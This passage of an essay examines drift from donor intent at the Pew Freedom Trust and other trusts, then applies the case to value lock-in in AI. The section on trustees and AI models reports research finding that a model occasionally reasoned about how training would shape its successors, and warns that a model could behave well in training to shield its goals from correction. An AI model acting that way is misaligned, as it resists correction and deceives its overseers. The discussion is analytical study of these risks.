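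That left the state attorney general, who must be notified of any court case that affects a charitable trust. But the attorney general represents the public, not the donor, and according to the outline, the office has to weigh the cost of enforcement against the practical benefit. Mayer (2003) found in *Donor Intent*, a tax lawyer's guide for donors, that suits against charities were rare and tended to come when a large part of a community stood to suffer directly. Nobody in Pennsylvania lost a hospital or a school because the Freedom Trust stopped paying for economic education. An attorney general who sued would also have had to show which grants came from the Freedom Trust.

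Courts can change a trust as well as enforce it. The doctrine of cy pres, Law French for "as near as possible", applies to a trust's purpose. If the purpose has become impossible, impracticable or unlawful, the court replaces it with one close to what the donor wanted. Newer versions of the rule also cover purposes that have become wasteful. The doctrine of deviation applies to the means, such as rules about investments or buildings. It is easier to satisfy, because the trustee has to show only that circumstances the donor did not foresee are interfering with the purpose.

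Courts have often refused requests to change a donor's purpose. Beryl Buck left oil stock worth $10 million for the benefit of Marin County, one of the richest counties in the United States, and within ten years the stock was worth $400 million. A trustee wanted to spend some of the income elsewhere around San Francisco, but in 1986 a California court refused because the money could still do some good in Marin. In 1999, the trustee of the Milton Hershey School applied for cy pres. Pennsylvania's attorney general objected that the founder's purpose was still workable, and the court denied the application.

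An application to drop free-market education from the Freedom Trust would probably have failed too, because teaching economics was clearly possible in the 1980s, when other conservative foundations were paying for it. But the trustees never had to apply, because they changed the giving one grant at a time, and trustees don't need a court's permission to make a grant. The law was strict about open requests to change a trust's purpose, but it provided no routine way to detect a gradual change in how trustees interpreted that purpose.

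### The Barnes and Wells cases

Albert Barnes, who made his fortune from an antiseptic, left much more detailed instructions than J. Howard Pew. His foundation opened in the Philadelphia suburb of Merion in 1925 to teach people about art. Its bylaws fixed where each picture hung, banned sales, loans and society parties, and described these rules as "unamendable". Barnes died in 1951, and the first lawsuit over public access began within six months. *Keeping Charity in Charitable Trust Law* (Eisenstein, 2003) reports 22 suits by 2002, when the foundation expected to lose more than $2 million a year.

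The Trusts and another Philadelphia foundation, Lenfest, offered to rescue the Barnes Foundation. They committed $80 million and promised to help raise the total to $150 million if a court let the collection move to the centre of Philadelphia. The plan would also end the limits on visitors and expand the board from five members to fifteen. Lincoln University, a historically Black institution that Barnes had allowed to nominate four of the five trustees, opposed the plan at first because the university would lose control of the board. In December 2004 the county court allowed the move as a deviation from Barnes's terms, and the new gallery opened in 2012.

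Critics of the Trusts can fairly resent that an organisation that had already left one donor's wishes behind paid to loosen another's restrictions. But the cases are legally quite different. The Barnes trustees argued in open court, with opponents present, that they could not keep teaching art under rules that were bankrupting them. The changes gave up Barnes's chosen building and governance but kept his general purpose, and the galleries in the new building reproduce his arrangement of the pictures. The Freedom Trust is still the same trust, with the same trustee, as in 1957, but the teaching that J. Howard wanted has largely disappeared.

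In the Wells case in 2024, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court protected the structure a donor had chosen for his gift. Richard Wells created a trust in 1956 to support the Virginia Military Institute, where he had studied. The institute's fundraising foundation later asked the courts to end the trust and give the foundation its money. State law allows this if the burdens of running a trust are "unreasonably out of proportion to the charitable benefits". Nonprofit Issues' *Court Affirms Trial Court Decision Denying Termination of Charitable Trust* reports that the court found the burdens did not meet that standard, so the trust continues.

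Wells had wanted the trust to be permanent, but that was not why the court kept it alive. As Justice Mundy (2024) describes the ruling in a partial dissent in *In re Trust B*, the majority thought the lower courts had been wrong to weigh that wish as a separate factor, because the demanding test for ending a trust already protects the donor. A trust with modest costs can therefore survive almost indefinitely, but its money may still not go where the donor intended. Compliance was easy to check in Wells's case because the trust had a single named recipient. It was harder to check in the case of J. Howard Pew, who had asked his trustee to promote a set of ideas.

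### Safeguards for donors

A narrow purpose is the simplest protection for a donor's intent, and it works best when an outsider can tell whether the trustee has followed it. Brody describes a donor who left money for the scout troops of Oskaloosa, Iowa. The regional scouting council took the money but set the town's budget as though the gift did not exist. In 2002 the Iowa Supreme Court told the council to spend it all on Oskaloosa's troops or lose it. The judges could check a budget, but they would have found it much harder to decide whether a research project on religion in public life "promoted recognition" that Christianity and freedom depend on each other. The Barnes case shows the opposite risk, that the more terms a donor specifies, the more of them can become unworkable over time.

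Donors can also give an outsider the power to object. Mayer notes that several states let a charity's founding documents require a third party's consent to any amendment. Such a requirement would have blocked a formal change to the Freedom Trust's purpose, but not a gradual change in its grants, so the outsider would also need the right to see the grants and to sue over them. The outsider also has its own interests. In the Wells case, the fundraising arm of the college that the trust supported tried to end the trust. Mayer also lists the supporting organization as one way to preserve donor intent, but the Pew trusts took that form in 2004, and it now ties J. Howard's money to a charity whose programmes he would largely have opposed.

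Regular audits would help address gradual change. New York already requires charitable corporations to keep separate accounts of restricted gifts and report each year on how they used them. The Pew accounts show that an ordinary financial audit is not enough, because it establishes that the charity spent the money but not whether the spending matched J. Howard's intent. A useful audit would publish the Freedom Trust's grants beside the full text of its deed and have someone outside the charity compare them. This would cost little and would have exposed the change by the late 1980s, though someone would still have needed standing to act on it.

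The most reliable safeguard is to spend the money while people who knew the donor are still in charge. Daniel Searle, an heir to a drug company, founded the Searle Freedom Trust in 1998 to support free-market research, and it had spent everything by 2025. Suppose J. Howard Pew had told Glenmede to spend his $100 million bequest over the 15 years after his death. With a return of 5 percent a year, the trust could have paid out

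$$\frac{100 \times 0.05}{1 - 1.05^{-15}} \approx \$9.6\text{ million a year.}$$

That is slightly more than all the family's trusts gave away in 1970, and four times what they gave conservative groups in 1981. The last payment would have come in 1986, the year Langfitt took over. A deadline would have left much less money for people who had never worked with J. Howard, though the committee could still have developed other interests before then.

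A deadline gives up whatever the fund could have done later. The Freedom Trust now holds more than $800 million, and a donor who thinks each generation must learn the value of liberty again may not want to stop funding those lessons after 15 years. Deadlines can also fail. Brody reports that an Illinois donor limited the Meyer Family Foundation to 50 years. When the time ran out, its three trustees asked to transfer its $11 million to a new foundation whose board they dominated. The attorney general objected that this would let them escape the limit. In 2003 an appeals court ruled two to one for the trustees, because the founding document let them choose where the money went.

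## What the case can and cannot show about fixing values in AI

Value lock-in means fixing a set of values so that later people or systems cannot easily change them. J. Howard Pew attempted this on a small scale, but within twenty years of his death his trustees were spending the money quite differently. The philosopher William MacAskill worries about global lock-in. *William MacAskill’s latest book is an argument for long-life philanthropy* (The Philanthropist, 2023) describes his view that humanity lives in an "age of plasticity" in which many moral outlooks coexist, and that these outlooks will probably converge and then become hard to change.

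How close Pew's deed came to lock-in depends on the definition. Toby Ord, another philosopher, counts a feature of civilisation as locked in when it is almost impossible to change. The deed came fairly close to meeting that test, since the law made the Freedom Trust's purpose hard to change. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) instead defines lock-in as a drop in uncertainty. Before lock-in, powerful actors might adopt many different values, and afterwards only a few remain at all likely. The deed failed this test because it left a great deal of uncertainty about what the trustees would do with the money.

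Writers who use philanthropy as evidence about the far future often argue from foundations in general. *How to get your values violated*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, blames the donors and argues that the third generation of a foundation's staff will have no more in common with the donor than the donor's dentist has. *Variously Effective Altruism*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that money sent into foundations ends up with "foundation style people". Applying these arguments to Pew, and from Pew to AI, is reasoning by analogy, and the analogy is better in some places than in others.

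### How fast founders' values fade

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) asked whether altruists should save their money for a later century. Saving pays if the investment return is higher than the yearly chance of losing the money. He assumed a return of at least 2 percent and thought the chance of loss was lower than that. Neither number was a measurement of value drift.

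A commenter replied that the main difficulty was building an institution that would keep acceptable values for 100 years. The commenter's impression was that charities with clear founding values keep them for about a decade after the founders leave. The only data in the reply were about people rather than institutions, with losses of 11 and 18 percent a year in two groups over five years. The commenter also gave a definition of the yearly rate. It starts from the share of resources that one expects to serve the founders' original mission after 100 years, and converts that share into an annual figure. If the rate *r* is constant, the share left after *t* years is

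$$S(t) = (1 - r)^t.$$

At 2 percent a year, 36 percent of the resources still serve the original mission after 50 years and 13 percent after 100.

*Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* credits the researcher Anders Sandberg with a more hopeful estimate, that nations have a 0.5 percent chance of ceasing to exist each year. But a reader of the essay pointed out that long-lived institutions have often survived by changing their values. The Catholic Church, for example, promotes quite different things now than it did in the 11th century.

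| Yearly rate | Basis | Share left after 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | How often nations cease to exist | 78% | 61% |
| 2% | MacAskill's assumed investment return | 36% | 13% |
| 10% | Charities keeping their values for about a decade | 0.5% | 0.003% |

The answer depends almost entirely on the rate of drift, and the Pew case does little to narrow that rate down. We can treat drift as a single event and assume it happened to the Freedom Trust within 20 years of Pew's death. The chance of that is about 33 percent at the 2 percent rate and 88 percent at the 10 percent rate. The case is two to three times as likely at the faster rate, which would be modest evidence for fast drift if someone had picked the trust at random.

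The Pew case cannot show how often foundations drift from their founders' intent. People tell the story because the Trusts drifted, and a foundation that does what its founder asked gets few articles. Critics could fill a list of foundations that drifted whether a third of all foundations drift or nine-tenths do. To estimate the rate, someone would have to start with all the foundations created in, say, the 1950s and follow each of them.

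The usual examples are also not independent. *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?* makes this point about waqfs, the endowments of Islamic law. If waqfs tend to fail together, any number of failures can be compatible with a low yearly risk. Ford, Pew and the other big American foundations changed in the same country, within a few decades of each other and in the same political direction, so they may be closer to one observation than to five.

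Drift can also reverse, which the formula leaves out. Bill Daniels, a cable television investor, died in 2000 and left his estate to the Daniels Fund, where professional staff with different views soon moved away from his approach. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Donor Intent Watch*, the directors then spent five years recovering his intentions. They read his letters, studied 25 years of his gifts, interviewed people who had known him, and put the results in the bylaws.

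Such reconstructions can reflect the heirs as much as the donor. Roy Park left no written mission for his foundation. His son broke away in 2003 to start a right-leaning foundation, and wrote a statement of his father's values based on the father's past giving. The son said the evidence supported the aims "that best reflected the interests of my side of the family".

The Pew case is more useful as a counterexample. In reply to the commenter, MacAskill suggested that donors could do better than typical foundations by writing precise values into a constitution and choosing their successors with great care. J. Howard Pew did both for the Freedom Trust, but it still moved away from his intent. One case is enough to show that these measures can fail, however people came to hear of it.

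### Trustees and AI models

The parts of a charitable trust have rough counterparts in AI.

| Pew trusts | AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Deed of trust | Written specification of a model's values | Developers expect to revise the specification |
| Successive trustees | Successive models | Developers shape each new model through training |
| Reinterpreting the deed | Retraining the model | Retraining changes the model itself |
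| Attorney general | Outside auditor | An auditor can test a model before its release |

The first pair differs in how long the documents are meant to last. Pew wrote for perpetuity. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, by the research organisation Forethought, notes that OpenAI writes its specification for models up to three months ahead, and that Anthropic expects important changes to the constitution it has written for its Claude models. Forethought argues that the behaviour these documents produce could still last much longer than the documents. Companies train new models partly on text from old ones. In experiments, a "student" model picked up its "teacher's" intentions even after researchers had removed every example of the teacher acting on them. Companies are also reluctant to rewrite a specification that many teams have agreed on, and customers build software that depends on how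 current models behave.

If this is right, AI has the opposite problem from Pew's. A specification meant to last a few months might shape models for years, whereas the instruction he meant to be permanent lost most of its influence in two decades. Forethought thinks developers can fairly easily train away a narrow, visible habit but may struggle to change a model's more abstract attitudes.

Incentives probably matter as much as documents. The commenter who estimated that charities stay loyal for about a decade left profit-seeking out of the comparison, because shareholders will push a company that neglects profit to return to it. Nobody had a similar stake in the Freedom Trust's lessons on inflation. By the same reasoning, the AI behaviours that customers rely on should be the most stable, and developers could lose a value customers don't care about without anyone complaining.

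*The Betrayal of Founders*, from the free-market Adam Smith Institute, blames drift from a founder's intent on professional managers who bring their own incentives and intellectual fashions to a dead founder's money. Unlike these managers, an AI system has no career to advance, but training might give it aims of its own, and it might try to protect them.

Some early evidence suggests that models can reason in this way. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, written for the safety group Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman (2026) reviewed transcripts from routine tests of GLM-5.3, a large language model. They found that it occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape later models. In some transcripts it considered that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely, and it took this into account when deciding what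 to do. Nobody had prompted this reasoning, and the test environments did not mention training. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* adds that models sometimes describe their successors as future versions of themselves.

GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. A model with such goals could behave well during training to keep them from being changed, then pursue them after release. Pew would have welcomed a trustee who resisted later pressure to change, but a developer who had given a model the wrong values would want it to accept correction. The finding concerns only occasional reasoning and does not establish that any model has kept its goals this way.

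Pennsylvania's attorney general had no routine way to see a gradual change in grants. An outside auditor of AI could look for gradual change by putting the same questions to each new model and comparing the answers, but it would need access at the right time. Højmark and Newman want researchers to study models throughout training, when this kind of reasoning is most dangerous, and they urge developers to publicly disclose any they find.

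Auditing the model would still not cover the people who own it. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and Elon Musk gave it roughly $44 million, which he says was for developing open-source AI that would be free to the public. It later set up for-profit subsidiaries and abandoned its commitment to open source. Musk sued its chief executive, Sam Altman, in February 2024 and demanded $150 billion. He never used the term "donor intent", but Philanthropy Roundtable treats the suit as a donor-intent dispute and believes OpenAI deliberately ignored his wishes. After a three-week trial, the jury found that he had sued too late.

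That outcome did not settle whether OpenAI had departed from the purpose of his gift, but it suggests that being alive, rich and willing to sue is not enough to protect a donor's intent. When an institution changes gradually, a donor who sues at the first sign has little evidence, and one who waits may miss the legal deadline. The dispute matters for AI because even a perfectly faithful model would not prevent drift in the company that trains it, and whoever controls that company can rewrite the specification and retrain the model.

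### Why software might keep its values longer

The trust analogy is weakest on memory and death. J. Howard Pew's successors could not ask him about emissions limits, a point Rimel emphasized. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would remove this difficulty. An institution could store an artificial mind that had discussed the founders' aims with them at length, and consult it when a new problem came up. Exact digital copies kept in many places would protect it against a local disaster.

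Their second step is about carrying out the founders' aims. AI systems could replace human staff, whose desire for status or survival competes with the institution's purpose. Even if a system's values shifted as it learned, the institution could restart an earlier version and ask for its judgment. It could also put a question to several systems with different experiences and follow the majority. If each system independently has a 1 percent chance of giving the wrong answer, the chance that at least two out of three are wrong is

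$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.03\%.$$

With five systems, the chance of a wrong majority falls to about 0.001 percent.

That calculation depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Glenmede's directors had similar backgrounds, so their views could change together. AI systems that share a design and training data could have the same weakness. Finnveden and colleagues propose giving the copies different information and letting them debate, which would help only if their errors had different causes.

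The third step is survival. They argue that if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. They claim this is feasible but say little about how likely it is. They consider the arguments about storage and survival solid, but are less sure that anyone can give AI the intended values and prevent drift. An ordinary company or charity would not have this backing from world powers, so a government, a competitor or its own board could still change it.

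Removing death might also do less to keep values fixed than it seems. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Sandberg estimating that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer. Glenmede is a kind of immortal trustee, but the use of the Freedom Trust's money still changed because the people running Glenmede changed.

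Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but he calls lock-in a weak point of his case. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, he describes his discussion of lock-in as "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that no in-depth technical report supports it. He relied partly on informal notes by Jess Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, which gives a fuller argument but still depends on technology that nobody has demonstrated.

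People might also reject AI lock-in because they disapprove of the methods. One of MacAskill's commenters thinks a ruthless enough state could already lock in its values through propaganda and oppression, and that citizens' disapproval is largely what stops liberal democracies from doing so. A reader of *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* doubts that faithful organisations gain power over time, since they have to compete with rivals that adapt freely. Finnveden and colleagues' answer to this applies only to an institution that is already dominant.

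### Whether anyone should want lock-in

Andrew Carnegie advised against binding trustees forever because conditions change, so his advice applies most strongly to fixed methods. MacAskill gives the example of Benjamin Franklin, who left money to be lent to apprentices starting a business, an aim that depended heavily on the economy of his day. A donor could accept Carnegie's advice about methods and still want the underlying values to last.

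MacAskill goes further and doubts that the values themselves should be permanent. Moral philosophers began to study some basic questions only recently (population ethics in the 1980s, by his account), so he expects later generations to understand more. He would rather have a "morally exploratory" world that keeps looking for better values. He acknowledges that this depends on a view about ethics. Drift may be a form of learning if there are moral truths to discover, but if values are simply a person's own commitments, a Victorian had good reason to leave money to a foundation for Victorian values, and J. Howard Pew had equally good reason to want his deed obeyed.

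There is also a case for fixing some values. *AGI and Lock-in* gives basic human rights as an example of something worth making permanent, and points out that a world without stable protections might eventually lock in something terrible. Forethought looked for AI traits that would be good in almost any future and found few, mainly honesty and impartiality. It left out strict corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to let people correct or redirect it, because a small group that controlled very powerful, obedient AI could use it to seize power.

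Finnveden and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an institution resists every change except those from sources it endorses, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. The founders would then have to say who may revise the values and by what procedure. The published part of Pew's deed has no such rule, which left his successors and Wooster to argue over whether the new giving was faithful to him. An AI developer that doesn't specify a procedure could face the same argument over whether retraining has improved a model's values or eroded them.
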